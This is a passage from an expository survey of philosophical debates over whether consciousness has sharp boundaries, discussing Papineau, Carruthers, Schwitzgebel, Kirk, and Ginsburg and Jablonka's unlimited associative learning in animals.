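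Papineau illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The Inuit had a traditional word for whale oil, and at some point people began to use a petroleum product that looked and worked just like it. The old word applied to the new substance if it meant anything with the right look and use, but not if it meant a substance of a certain chemical or biological type. Until then nobody had needed to choose between these meanings, so there is probably no answer to whether the word applied. Papineau thinks that "Is the double in pain?" has no answer for the same reason, and that not even God could supply one.

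Many people will feel that pain differs from whale oil, because once speakers have decided how to use the word "whale oil" there is nothing left to ask, but after any decision about the word "pain" we would still want to know whether the double hurts. Papineau thinks we feel this way because we unreflectively imagine pain as a further property, on top of the chemistry and the pattern. He compares us to someone who knows the new oil's origin, chemistry and uses, and still asks whether it is really whale oil. He traces the mistake to the way phenomenal concepts resemble quotation. A person who thinks of a pain from the inside has or imagines the pain itself, whereas a description of the brain contains no pain and so seems to leave something out.

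This explanation should worry materialists who believe there is a definite answer about the double, because they already deny that pain is a further property. It gives others little reason to change their minds.

### An octopus and three candidates

If the candidate properties require different capacities, there is no single number of capacities that experience requires. Suppose, for example, that three properties always occur together in healthy human adults: a certain kind of activity in the cortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain), a global workspace, and higher-order representation, meaning that the brain represents its own states. Suppose also that the relevant capacities are the six from the earlier invented example, and that an octopus, which has no cortex, has all of them except self-monitoring.

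| Candidate for what "experience" refers to | Capacities it requires | Does the octopus have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical activity | None of the six | No |
| Global workspace | Selective attention, global workspace | Yes |
| Higher-order representation | Selective attention, global workspace, self-monitoring | No |

The octopus has experience if the word "experience" refers to the workspace, but not if it refers to either of the other two properties. If Papineau is right that nothing settles which property the word refers to, there is no fact about whether the octopus has experience, or about whether the least number of capacities is zero, two or three. Better measurements of the octopus would not settle either question, even if each property has a precise boundary.

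Counting capacities does not help much here. The octopus has five of the six capacities and a mammal foetus with the right cortical activity has none, yet their status is equally indeterminate. If the octopus acquired self-monitoring, it would have all six but still fail the cortical test, so its status would still be indeterminate. If the vagueness were only about how many capacities are enough, a being with all six would be a clear case. If one of the candidate properties is a kind of tissue or chemistry, no list of capacities can guarantee experience.

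Experience would still be definitely present in a being that has every candidate property and definitely absent in one that has none. How many animals fall in between depends on how narrowly one describes the candidates. If the first candidate is cortical activity exactly as it occurs in humans, even chimpanzees lack it, but if it is any broadly similar activity in nerve cells, the octopus may have it too. Papineau expects the indeterminacy to be wide. He lists cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones, and sees no reason to think the phrase "something it is like" has a sharp boundary anywhere among them. Chin defends a similar view, based on kinds that overlap in humans.

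### Carruthers on animals

Papineau's argument works only if several candidates remain plausible. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks one of them, the global workspace, has proved better than the others, but he still concludes that there is no fact about which animals have experience.

Carruthers (2020), in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, starts from the claim that human experience is all-or-nothing. In his view people can be half awake, or hear only an indistinct murmur of voices, but they cannot half have an experience. He thinks brain research supports this, because a signal in the human brain either crosses a threshold and spreads through the whole workspace, which neuroscientists call "global ignition", or fails to. (Schwitzgebel, as noted earlier, thinks that some measurements fall in between.)

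Many animals have something like a workspace, but the systems that receive its signals differ from ours. A monkey's brain might use a signal for planning but not for speech or for reflecting on its own mind. Species also resemble humans in different respects, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale of similarity. Carruthers has ruled out degrees of experience, so he cannot say that an animal has more of it the more its workspace resembles ours. He also thinks that nothing in the way people use their concepts of their own experience fixes how much similarity is enough. Scientists could choose a boundary but not discover one. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, a set of slides for a talk, Carruthers (2018) imagines that we know everything about how a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee functions. Classifying the animal as conscious would then tell us nothing more about it.

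Perhaps the boundary could follow some division in nature. Carruthers considers this in his 2019 book, *Human and Animal Minds*, which Simon's review describes in detail. One option is to attribute experience to any animal whose mind has a "centre", a single set of representations around which it coordinates its activities. Many animals would then definitely have experience. Carruthers rejects this option because he thinks a theory of experience must explain why people find experience so puzzling and can imagine zombies, and having a centre does not explain that. The explanation also requires systems that can think about experience, which most animals seem to lack.

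Simon objects that a word can refer to a natural grouping even if nobody who uses it intends to refer to one. If so, there could be a fact about animals that people's use of their concepts doesn't reveal. A theory could also explain human puzzlement by something only humans have, while experience itself depends on something humans share with mice, so Carruthers needs a reason to treat the two as inseparable.

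In *The Positive Semantic Argument* (2020), Carruthers asks what would make it true that a monkey has a state like *this* one of his own. He compares the question to a house-hunter visiting part of a city and saying, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live", without being able to say exactly why. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if a person with the same tendencies to judge would say so after seeing it. To apply this test to the monkey, we would have to give its mind the person's tendencies and ask whether they would detect a state like *this*. But a monkey with those tendencies could reflect on its own mental states, which would make its mind far more human than it is, so the test gives no result for the actual monkey. Carruthers calls the problem "a sort of indeterminacy" rather than vagueness or ambiguity.

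A reader of the post asked whether this shows only that monkeys lack the *concept* of experience. Carruthers replied that the concept is first-personal, so his test fixes whether it applies to another mind. But the comparison with house-hunting also suggests a different conclusion, because visiting a neighbourhood doesn't change it, whereas adding human judgement to a monkey changes what we wanted to know about. Someone could reasonably decide that the test is a bad one, and that the question about the monkey has an answer that the test cannot reveal.

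Carruthers accepts that his argument also applies to human infants and some adults with brain damage. Black (2020), in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*, argues that it extends to healthy adults too, because they also differ in their mental capacities. If nothing fixes how similar a workspace must be to one's own, there may be no fact about whether one's neighbour has experience. Carruthers can answer that his test works for ordinary adults, because they already have the required tendencies to judge. This answer protects the second argument, but the first still needs an explanation of why the differences between adults are too small to matter.

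Carruthers claims that experience has no degrees, but that it can be indeterminate whether a being has it. Jonathan Birch, in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, accuses him of a double standard, because he treats the common intuition that experience has no degrees as beyond scientific challenge but gives up another common intuition, that there is always a fact about whether experience is present. Birch adds that experience may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely have. Simon suggests making Carruthers's two claims consistent by limiting the first to beings that definitely have experience. Each of their mental states would then be definitely conscious or definitely not, and nothing would follow about infants or salmon. However, Simon doubts that introspection can establish even this limited claim, since introspection would have to exclude every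 kind of indeterminacy.

### Whether anyone has experience

Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, only seems to exist. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, argue that illusionists and materialists such as Papineau disagree only about how to use a word, though the disagreement looks much deeper. Both sides believe that everything in the world is physical. Illusionists add that nothing physical could count as conscious, because the concept of consciousness requires features that no physical thing could have. The materialists deny that the concept requires those features.

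Brown and Papineau compare two episodes in the history of science. Physicists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. When they learned that no such fluid exists, they concluded that there is no caloric. Astronomers once believed that the stars were fixed in rotating spheres. When they learned that there are no spheres, they concluded that stars are different from what people had thought. Brown and Papineau think that, before these discoveries, the meanings of the words did not settle whether caloric had to be a fluid or whether a star had to be fixed in a sphere. While everyone believed in the spheres, nobody had a reason to decide whether a star without one would still be a star. Scientists had to choose only when the belief turned out to be false, and they could have chosen differently.

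Until recently, most people assumed that experience was not physical, so nobody needed to decide whether a state had to be non-physical to count as "conscious". If everything is physical, we can say either that experience is physical or that there is none, and past usage permits both. Brown and Papineau prefer to say that experience is physical for practical reasons, but do not claim that this is more accurate.

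One objection is that people find it very natural to think of experience as non-physical, which might show that being non-physical is part of the concept. Defenders of the view reply that people once found it just as natural to think that stars were fixed in spheres. The example shows that people can be strongly inclined to believe something without that belief being part of a word's meaning, but it doesn't prove that this is so for experience.

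If Brown and Papineau are right, the answer to the question about required capacities depends on how we use the word "experience". On the illusionist's use, no set of capacities is enough for experience in a physical world, but on the materialist's use, some set might be. Brown and Papineau add that their argument does not make it indeterminate whether cats are conscious. The concept might be clear that the way cats perceive and control their actions is enough, provided that cats also meet any further requirements illusionists impose. The argument leaves open whether the concept is in fact that clear about cats or shrimps.

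### The property that the examples share

Schwitzgebel agrees that "conscious" has unclear cases but doubts that they arise in the way Papineau describes. He thinks the word refers to the one obvious property that his examples of experience share. People may not know which physical property it is, or whether it is physical at all, but that does not make it unclear what the word refers to.

Papineau can answer that the examples share several properties. The examples all come from human beings, in whom the neural activity, the functional pattern and perhaps the higher-order representation occur together. People can't tell which of these they are noticing when they notice that the examples have something in common, because phenomenal concepts carry no information about what underlies an experience. If Schwitzgebel means some further property that accompanies all the candidates, a materialist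 has to deny that it exists. If he means one of the candidates, he has to say what makes it the one people notice. He might say that one of them is a more natural grouping than the others, but pointing to the examples is not enough to show this.

Papineau's position is easier to accept for pain than for experience in general. He says that the silicon double definitely feels however it feels, and that the only open question is whether this is similar enough to human pain to count as "pain". That makes sense if the double has some experience. When the question is whether it has any, he says that its "mode of being" is definite, and that the only open question is whether this is enough like ours to count as "conscious". But he thinks stones have a mode of being too, so having one cannot mean feeling something. People who think that a being must either have experience or lack it will object that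 he is no longer talking about experience. He would reply that they are again imagining experience as something extra.

Schwitzgebel's argument for unclear cases does not depend on which side of this dispute is right, as long as each candidate property has its own unclear cases.

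## The view that experience is real but has blurred edges

Schwitzgebel thinks experience is a single real property with borderline cases. In his view, some beings definitely have it, others definitely lack it, and for some in between there is no fact of the matter. He compares having experience to being green. Borderline shades such as turquoise don't show that leaves have no colour, or that "green" has several meanings.

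This differs from the view that the word "conscious" is loose. Sloman thinks two scientists who disagree about whether a rat is conscious may be talking about different capabilities. Schwitzgebel thinks they could mean the same property and accept the same correct theory of it, and the rat could still be a borderline case. A good theory would still let them describe the borderline cases. Suppose the global workspace theory were true, and scientists knew that a workspace of one size was clearly enough for experience and one a thousand units smaller was clearly too small. They could study the sizes in between and find out which animals have them, but they would not find a size at which experience begins.

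### Four options

Schwitzgebel's argument starts with four options that cover every possibility: nothing has experience, everything has it, a sharp boundary separates the systems that have it from those that don't, or there are borderline cases.

If there is a sharp boundary, one species of toad might have just enough of what experience requires, while a nearly identical species has slightly too little. Or the boundary might lie in the human past, between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*. If there are borderline cases, they might include only jellyfish and their close relatives, or everything from jellyfish to lizards.

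Schwitzgebel thinks that most people who choose one of the first two options will still face the question of where experience begins. Panpsychists, who hold that everything has experience, must say whether every pair of electrons and every scattered collection of particles has its own experience. If they say yes, each particle in a reader's body belongs to roughly 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. If they say no, they need either a sharp or a blurred boundary between the collections that have experience and those that do not.

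Those who say that nothing has experience, such as illusionists, usually object to the philosophers' idea of it. Schwitzgebel offers them a substitute, "quasi-consciousness", which is whatever scientifically acceptable psychological property the standard examples of experience have and the standard examples of its absence lack. If several properties fit, they should choose the one most useful to science. Some systems will have quasi-consciousness and others won't, so they still face the question of the boundary. The substitute works only if at least one property fits the examples, and someone who thinks that a toothache and a passing thought have nothing important in common could deny that any does. Papineau might add that two properties could be equally useful, but that would only introduce further indeterminacy.

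### A graded basis

Schwitzgebel calls baldness a categorical property with a graded basis, because it has clear cases even though amounts of hair come in degrees. His main premise is that nearly every naturalistic theory (one that explains experience by ordinary biological or functional processes) gives experience a graded basis too. On such theories, a being has experience if it has enough of something, with no exact cutoff. He argues in an earlier blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), that some theory of this sort is probably true, since otherwise a science of consciousness is much further off than even most pessimists think.

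The premise fits broadcast theories well. On these theories, which include the global workspace theory and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of consciousness as "fame in the brain", a state is conscious if enough other processes can use its results. Suppose a driver hears a distant siren. She eases off the accelerator and begins to change her plan for the next junction, but the sound fades before she could have mentioned it, and a minute later she has forgotten it. The signal was available to some processes but not others, for perhaps half a second. These theories don't specify how many processes a signal must reach or for how long.

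Learning theories give a similar result. Bees have the open-ended learning by association that Ginsburg and Jablonka connect with experience, while sea hares, a group of simple sea slugs, apparently lack it. A snail that could learn the meaning of new combinations of smells, but not of new combinations of sights, would partly meet the requirement. A theorist could try to make the requirement exact by demanding that an animal be able to learn *any* new combination, but then bees would probably fail, and so might people. Demanding only one combination would let in much simpler animals, and it could still be unclear whether an animal had learned the combination or only its parts.

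Theories based on self-representation are a harder test, because it may seem that a brain either represents its own states or doesn't. Schwitzgebel says briefly that self-representation is either graded or depends on something graded. When a rat hesitates before a difficult choice, its brain may be representing the rat's uncertainty, or it may just be slow to act on weak signals. We can imagine a series of brains, from one with a circuit that slows the rat down in a single task to one that tracks the rat's uncertainty in every task and makes it look for more information. It is hard to say where in the series self-representation begins, but this could be because nobody has an exact account of representation. The premise is therefore less secure here than for broadcast theories.

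Other theories involve the frequencies at which brain activity oscillates, loops that feed signals back to earlier stages of processing, or the integration of information. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists these and concludes that any exact cut-off for how much is enough would be arbitrary.

If capacities come in degrees, even a definite number of required capacities would not give experience a sharp boundary. Suppose experience required at least four of the six capacities in the earlier invented example, and a snail clearly has three, clearly lacks two, and is a borderline case for the sixth, flexible learning. The snail would then be a borderline case of having four, so there would be no fact about whether it has experience.

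Someone could accept that the basis of experience is graded and still hold that experience has a sharp boundary. Experience might be identical with exactly one of many precise properties, such as having a workspace of at least 500 units, or of at least 501. Schwitzgebel replies that either something important changes at that size or nothing does. He thinks the evidence counts against a sudden, wide-ranging change in every case. If nothing important changes, there is no reason to care about this property more than similar ones, and experience begins to look vague at the edges, as baldness is.

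He aims his argument at people who accept a naturalistic theory and reject both extremes. Someone who is certain that borderline cases are impossible can reject the theories instead, as he acknowledges. In *Vagueness and zombies*, Simon (2016) argues that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases. He points out that the leading theories use vague terms, so if he is right, none of them can be more than approximately correct. Whether to doubt the theories or Simon's argument depends partly on how much weight a theory of experience should give to the intuition that experience is either there or not.

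### The Luminous Penny

A boundary can be sharp even if the change across it is small. Schwitzgebel describes a rival position, the Luminous Penny View, on which the boundary separates beings with no experience from beings with a tiny amount. He compares experience to money. Someone with one cent can buy hardly more than someone with nothing, but having some money is still definitely different from having none. A stone would have nothing, while a sea anemone might have $1.50 worth of experience, perhaps a barely felt impulse to withdraw from something harmful and, at another moment, a general sense of the current sweeping past. A human adult, with detailed experience in several senses at once, would be a millionaire.

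In his blog post, Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher Charles Siewert with another illustration. A person's visual field shrinks until only a tiny grey dot remains, and then the dot disappears. The field shrinks gradually, but the last step is from some visual experience to none.

Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy as saying that people are always either conscious or not, and that the rest is a matter of how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. This is much like Searle's comparison to a switch and dimmer. Hohwy was discussing patients with severe brain injuries, and his remark doesn't imply that experience starts out very slight. The Luminous Penny View adds that claim, which can explain why nobody has noticed a boundary. If the first experience is so slight, the animals on either side of the boundary should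 look almost exactly alike.

Schwitzgebel's main objection is that it is hard to find an animal with just one speck of experience. If a lizard has visual experience, that experience is presumably about as detailed as its vision, which takes in much more than a grey dot. It would be odd for a lizard to have experience but no visual experience, since it is hard to say what would be left, except perhaps a bare striving or a thought like "here, now". Ants and snails are simpler, but their senses also pick up a lot of detail, so the same reasoning applies to them. David Chalmers follows this line of thought down to a thermostat, which can register only "too cold" or "okay". A defender of the Luminous Penny must therefore either accept something close to panpsychism or claim that some fairly complex animal has rich senses but only a single dot of experience.

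A similar problem arises when a person wakes from dreamless sleep. The brain passes through complicated states before reaching normal waking, and none of them looks simple enough to produce exactly one speck of experience. If experience requires self-representation, a defender of a sharp boundary needs there to be an animal whose only thought about itself is something like "I exist".

The defender can reply that rich senses don't guarantee rich experience. Schwitzgebel's own examples show that much of the processing in human vision involves no experience, so a lizard might use detailed visual information and experience almost none of it. A hypothetical animal might have twenty separate reflexes, each guided by good eyesight, and one alarm signal that reaches every part of its nervous system. On a broadcast theory, the alarm might be the only thing it ever experiences. Schwitzgebel says only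 that it seems natural for experience to match sensory capacity, and this example suggests that an animal's experience could be much poorer than its senses.

The defender could also distinguish the amount of experience from its detail. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee starts from the common metaphor that a conscious being has the lights on inside. He thinks "consciousness" can refer either to the light, which is whatever makes a being feel some way at all, or to the lit room, which is the way it feels. A room full of furniture can be dimly lit, so a lizard might have very little experience but a lot of detail in it. The defender would then have to explain what the brightness is. Lee thinks nobody can be sure whether the light comes in degrees until we know more about what it is.

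These replies make the search for a suitable animal look less hopeless, but they don't explain how something graded produces a sharp boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every nervous system has a broadcasting score from 0 to 100. A being with a score of 40 or less has no experience, and above 40 the amount of experience equals the score minus 40. A being that scores 41 then has one unit of experience. The onset is as slight as the defender wants, but nothing explains why experience starts at 40 rather than 39 or 41. A start just above zero would have a natural explanation, but then a jellyfish with only a little broadcasting would have experience. The score may also be inexact, because it may be unclear whether two clumps of nerve cells are one system or two. A being near 40 could then still be a borderline case.

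In IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, the philosopher William Lycan writes that wherever there is any degree of awareness of one's own mental state, there is something it is like to be in that state. This puts the boundary of experience at the start of the scale of self-awareness. A post on the blog Conscious Entities, *degrees of consciousness* (2019), objects that this is not enough to show that experience itself has no degrees. That objection is not a problem for the Luminous Penny, which allows for degrees. The rat's hesitation is more of a problem, because it may be unclear whether a brain has any awareness of its own states, and the boundary at "any degree" would then be blurred too.

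### Whether "conscious" works like "wet"

Some researchers ask which creatures are more conscious than others, but some think the question makes no sense. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) defend the question in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*. They argue that "conscious", in the sense at issue here, sometimes functions as a minimal-standard gradable adjective. A gradable adjective combines with expressions such as "slightly" and "more than" and is associated with a property that comes in degrees. It has a minimal standard if any amount of the property above the minimum is enough for the word to apply.

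"Wet" is a standard example. A towel with a few drops of water on it is wet, though less wet than a soaked one. "Tall" is different, because a person can have some height without being tall. If "conscious" works like "wet", a sea anemone with very slight experience is conscious without qualification, though a human being can still be more conscious.

Schwitzgebel considers that measuring experience in amounts may be a mistake, in which case the comparison with money fails. Lee and Mankowitz give the defender of the Luminous Penny View a reason to think that talk of amounts makes sense. Simon also combines the two halves of the view. He allows that "phenomenally conscious" is a minimum-standard adjective and that experience varies in intensity, but denies that it can be partly true that a being has experience.

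However, the meaning of the word does not determine whether the boundary is sharp. Lee points out that mass comes in degrees, but whether something has mass is never a matter of degree. Wetness may be different. As a towel dries, there may be no exact moment when the last water leaves it, since water in the fibres and moisture from the air can be hard to tell apart. So "any amount above zero" gives a sharp boundary only if there is a sharp difference between zero and a little. Schwitzgebel and his opponents disagree about whether there is such a difference for experience.

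"Wet" also raises a difficulty that Dinges (2023) discusses for adjectives of this kind. If "bent" applies to any stick that is not perfectly straight, nearly every stick is bent, and there would seem to be little point in calling one bent. Yet people often learn something from "The stick is bent." Some linguists and philosophers answer that people speak loosely and call a slightly bent stick "straight". Dinges argues that existing theories of loose talk do not support this answer and offers a revised one.

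The same difficulty would arise for "conscious" if experience were just broadcasting and any amount of it were enough. The word might then apply to snails, jellyfish and some quite simple machines. A defender could say that people who call jellyfish "not conscious" only mean that jellyfish have too little experience to mention, but many of them surely mean that jellyfish feel nothing. The defender could instead say that the scale measures experience rather than broadcasting, so a jellyfish may be at zero. That avoids the unwelcome result but again raises the question of how much broadcasting it takes to get above zero.

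### Where the borderline cases might be

Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases of experience wherever a series of tiny steps leads from clear absence of experience to clear presence, unless there is evidence of a sudden change at the right point in the series. He does not claim that any particular creature or state is a borderline case.

Which animals are likely to be borderline cases depends on which theory is true. If experience requires flexible learning of the kind bees have, land snails and slugs might be borderline, since some of them may learn more flexibly than sea hares do. If it requires sophisticated self-representation, the borderline cases might be social mammals and birds that understand other minds fairly well but less well than humans do. These could include dogs, which Schwitzgebel elsewhere cites as animals that definitely have experience. Anyone who treats dogs as a clear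 case would find such a theory hard to accept.

A human foetus may pass through a stage at which it is indeterminate whether it has any experience. Such a stage is likely if a fertilised egg has no experience, a newborn baby does, and no sudden change in the foetus's brain or behaviour brings experience with it. Schwitzgebel presumes that the stage comes after at least some nerve cells have become specialised. When it starts and how long it lasts depend on which theory of experience is correct.

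Adults may pass through borderline states as they come out of dreamless sleep or anaesthesia, or recover from a brain injury. Carruthers says in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that being half awake definitely feels like something. This doesn't count against borderline states, because Schwitzgebel also treats a dazed, confused awakening as a definite experience. A borderline state would have to occur nearer to unconsciousness, when it was not yet definite that the person felt even dazed. A person who passes through such states is still a conscious being, but a snail that never got beyond them would be a borderline case of a conscious being.

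Some of his other candidates occur in people who are wide awake. If a picture appears for 200 milliseconds before another image replaces it, most people consciously see it. At 30 milliseconds they ordinarily don't, though the picture may affect what they do later. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether there was a picture. There might be a definite fact about whether they experienced it that they can't report, or the experience itself might be borderline. Similar doubts arise about the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes, the hum of an ignored refrigerator, and thoughts that seem to be at the edge of awareness.

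Tye once proposed a tone that slowly fades into silence as an example of borderline experience. He later rejected the example because he came to think that the listener hears something throughout, first the tone and then silence. On this description, what the listener hears changes, but they are definitely having an auditory experience the whole time. The other everyday examples may be redescribed in a similar way, either as definite experiences of something faint or as definite absences of experience that people are unsure about. Schwitzgebel's case therefore depends much more on the graded basis of experience than on any of these examples.

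## The view that science can find the required capacities

Long before people knew what gold was, they recognised it by its colour, weight, softness and resistance to rust, and they argued over lumps that passed some of these tests and failed others. Chemists eventually found that every atom of gold has 79 protons, which explains why gold's other properties occur together. People could then settle arguments about particular lumps without deciding how many of the old tests a lump must pass.

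Gold is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and has an underlying character that science can discover. Some researchers think that experience is a natural kind too, and that people who argue about whether frogs have experience are in the same position as people who argued about gold before modern chemistry. If so, the disagreement Sloman observes among scientists about what consciousness is would show only that the research is unfinished. Once scientists knew the underlying character of experience, they could work out which capacities it requires, and might learn that some capacities on today's lists have little to do with it.

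As Chin explains, natural kinds reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests, so they support predictions. A jeweller who learns that a ring is pure gold can predict its melting point. If experience is a natural kind, then learning that octopuses have it should let biologists predict things about octopuses that nobody has tested yet.

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that compare people's brain activity, and what they can do afterwards, when they consciously see a picture and when it appears too briefly for them to consciously see it. If many of the differences come from one mechanism, that mechanism is a good candidate for the underlying nature of experience. But these experiments depend on people reporting what they saw, so applying the results to animals that can't report, such as frogs, requires a further argument.

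### Kirk's basic package

Robert Kirk, in *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), describes a cook charged with cruelty to animals for putting live prawns on a hot plate. The case collapsed because nobody could get expert advice on whether prawns feel pain. Kirk thinks more biology would supply only part of the answer. Someone who knew everything about a prawn's nervous system would still have to know which facts matter, and he considers that largely a philosophical question. He answers it with a list of capacities that biologists could then look for.

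He arrives at the list by comparing animals of increasing flexibility. The simplest respond to each stimulus in a fixed way. A dragonfly can learn to return to its own perch, but this may only attach an old response to a new trigger. Kirk thinks the important change comes when an animal can monitor its own response and alter it, as a dragonfly would if it noticed that a bird was anticipating its usual zigzag and changed course. He uses the word "decider" for a creature that has the following six capacities, which he calls the basic package:

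1. It starts and controls its own behaviour, using information it is receiving or has stored.
2. It acquires and retains information about its surroundings.
3. It interprets information.
4. It assesses its situation.
5. It chooses between courses of action.
6. It has goals.

A magpie that sees something egg-shaped may use all six of Kirk's capacities. It has to tell an egg from a pebble, and if it hears what could be a person approaching, it has to choose between grabbing the egg and flying away. Kirk defines these capacities without presupposing experience, so even people who believe zombies are possible can agree that a zombie would have them.

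The six capacities depend on one another. To control its behaviour, the magpie needs information about the effects of its actions. It must interpret that information to assess its situation, and without goals it has no reason to choose one action over another. Kirk once thought that a creature must therefore have all six capacities or none. If he was right, there is hardly any question about how many are enough, because only two combinations are possible, rather than the 64 that six independent capacities would allow. He later weakened the claim, because each capacity comes in degrees and some systems seem to have a few of them in some sense. He still denies that such systems control their own behaviour.

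Kirk also doubts that the basic package is enough for conscious perception. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. Kirk imagines a "rabbitoid" that is in a similar position with all its senses. An ordinary rabbit eating lettuce can respond to a fox as soon as it sees it. The rabbitoid also takes in information about the fox, but can use it only by searching its memory or waiting for it to come to mind. If nothing prompts the search, the rabbitoid goes on eating.

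The ordinary rabbit's information has what Kirk calls direct activity. The rabbit can act on it immediately, without guessing or recalling anything ("instantaneity"). Even information irrelevant to what the rabbit is trying to do affects how it interprets and assesses its situation ("priority"), so the rabbit can give up the lettuce and run.

Kirk claims that the basic package and direct activity are both necessary for conscious perception, and together sufficient for it. The claim of sufficiency depends on his argument that zombies are inconceivable, so it won't persuade readers who reject that argument. He argues that the basic package is necessary because information belongs to a creature only if the creature can use it. A camera, for example, takes in information for the photographer but perceives nothing itself. He makes the same point about imaginary beings that cannot use what they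 take in to guide their movements or their thoughts, unlike paralysed people, who can still direct their thoughts. However, he has defined perception "in the full sense" as something that guides behaviour, so these beings lack it by definition. Someone who thinks these beings could still feel the warmth of the sun needs a further reason to change their mind.

The list also applies only to perception. Kirk doesn't claim that every kind of experience requires it, and he allows that a brain in a vat could have experiences without perceiving anything. So even if he is right, he has not shown what a being needs in order to have any experience at all.

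He also does not think that experience has a sharp boundary. He expects a great many creatures to be borderline cases of having the basic package, and concludes that it can also be indeterminate whether a creature consciously perceives. He considers it a prejudice to believe that conscious perception must be either present or absent. He cites a blindsight patient known as DB, who insisted he saw nothing but sometimes said he perhaps had a "feeling" of something approaching. This is weak evidence, because DB may have had a definite but faint experience that he found hard to describe.

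Kirk denies that the basic package is a natural kind. He compares it to walking on two legs, which many species and some machines do. A list of requirements can therefore be definite even if the creatures that meet it do not share an underlying nature in the way samples of gold do.

### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka, who connect experience with open-ended learning, borrow their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that together are enough for it. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single property that would require all of them, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce descendants that vary in an open-ended way.

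Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply this method to experience. They begin with eight hallmarks.

| Hallmark | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to these and other systems |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives a blue box, rather than separate blueness and boxness |
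| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out from the rest |
| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body |
| Integration over time | The animal combines information from different moments |
| An evaluative system | Things have positive or negative value for the animal |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and carries them out with a body |
| Registration of self and other | The animal distinguishes the effects of its own movements from other events |

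They then look for one ability that requires all eight, and propose unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can form so many associations that it could never form all of them in one lifetime. The ability has five features:

1. The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
2. The combination can be entirely new to it.
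3. It can build one association on another. If a bell has come to signal food, for example, it can learn that a light signals the bell.
4. It can connect a signal with an event that follows after a gap (trace conditioning).
5. It can quickly change the value it gives to something, for example when a predator moves in near a source of food.

Birch and colleagues argue for each hallmark by naming something an animal could not do without it. An animal needs binding, for example, to treat the colours, the buzzing and the smell as one object. To learn what its actions achieve, it has to distinguish their effects from other events.

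They claim that the eight hallmarks are together sufficient for experience in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature, but they do not claim that any of them is necessary. They point out that a longer and more demanding list is more likely to be sufficient. Eight is therefore not a threshold, and an animal with only five of the hallmarks could also have experience. Similarly, they treat finding unlimited associative learning in an animal as evidence that it has experience, but they do not take a failure to find it as showing that the animal has none.

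The list's authority comes from agreement among researchers, and that agreement is incomplete. Some higher-order theorists deny that the eight hallmarks are enough for experience, because they think a creature must also represent its own mental states. Panpsychists can agree that the hallmarks are enough, but they think experience requires much less.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, make the stronger claim that the brain processes behind a slightly revised list of eight capacities *constitute* minimal experience, as certain chemical processes constitute life. This suggests that the processes are both necessary and sufficient, at least in living things. The learning itself isn't necessary, because they think human babies feel hunger before they can show unlimited associative learning. Such learning depends on memories that take time to build up, but babies are born with the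 brain organisation that evolved to make it possible. This brings the proposal closer to the example of gold, since the requirement is now an underlying organisation, and what a creature can do is only a sign of it.

Like Kirk, Birch and colleagues accept borderline cases. They compare them to very simple chemical systems that maintain themselves but are not clearly alive.

Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute unlimited associative learning to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. By 2020, experimenters had found separate components of this learning in rats, pigeons and goldfish, but Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of the components in combination.

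Kirk is less sure about honeybees. He describes an experiment in which Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze past a coloured disc and take the branch marked with the same colour. The bees could then apply the rule "choose the same one" to new stimuli, including stimuli for a different sense. Kirk thinks bees might be able to do this and still be complicated reflex systems, because it is unclear whether the whole bee interprets the information and makes a decision or some part of its brain triggers the behaviour. Both lists are definite, but they can lead to different verdicts on the same animal.

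### Abilities as evidence

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, avoids listing sufficient conditions for experience. He thinks any list based on human beings faces a dilemma. A healthy human brain with a complete global workspace is very probably enough for experience, but no other animal has the complete human system, which sends information to speech and to reasoning about other minds. A theorist could drop speech from the requirement, and then other parts of the system, but each omission would weaken the evidence that what remains is enough, because more of that evidence would have to come from beings that cannot report their experiences.

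He starts instead from the facilitation hypothesis, which is that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to use on it than unconscious perception does. He suggests three abilities that may belong to the cluster.

The first is trace conditioning. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and felt a puff of air in the eye a second later. They learned to blink at the right time only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. The second is quickly learning that a rule has been reversed. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed the relationship. People who had consciously seen the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials, but people who had perceived them only unconsciously did not. The third, learning to associate stimuli from different senses,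 has weaker support, because one study suggests that people can link sights and sounds they perceive unconsciously.

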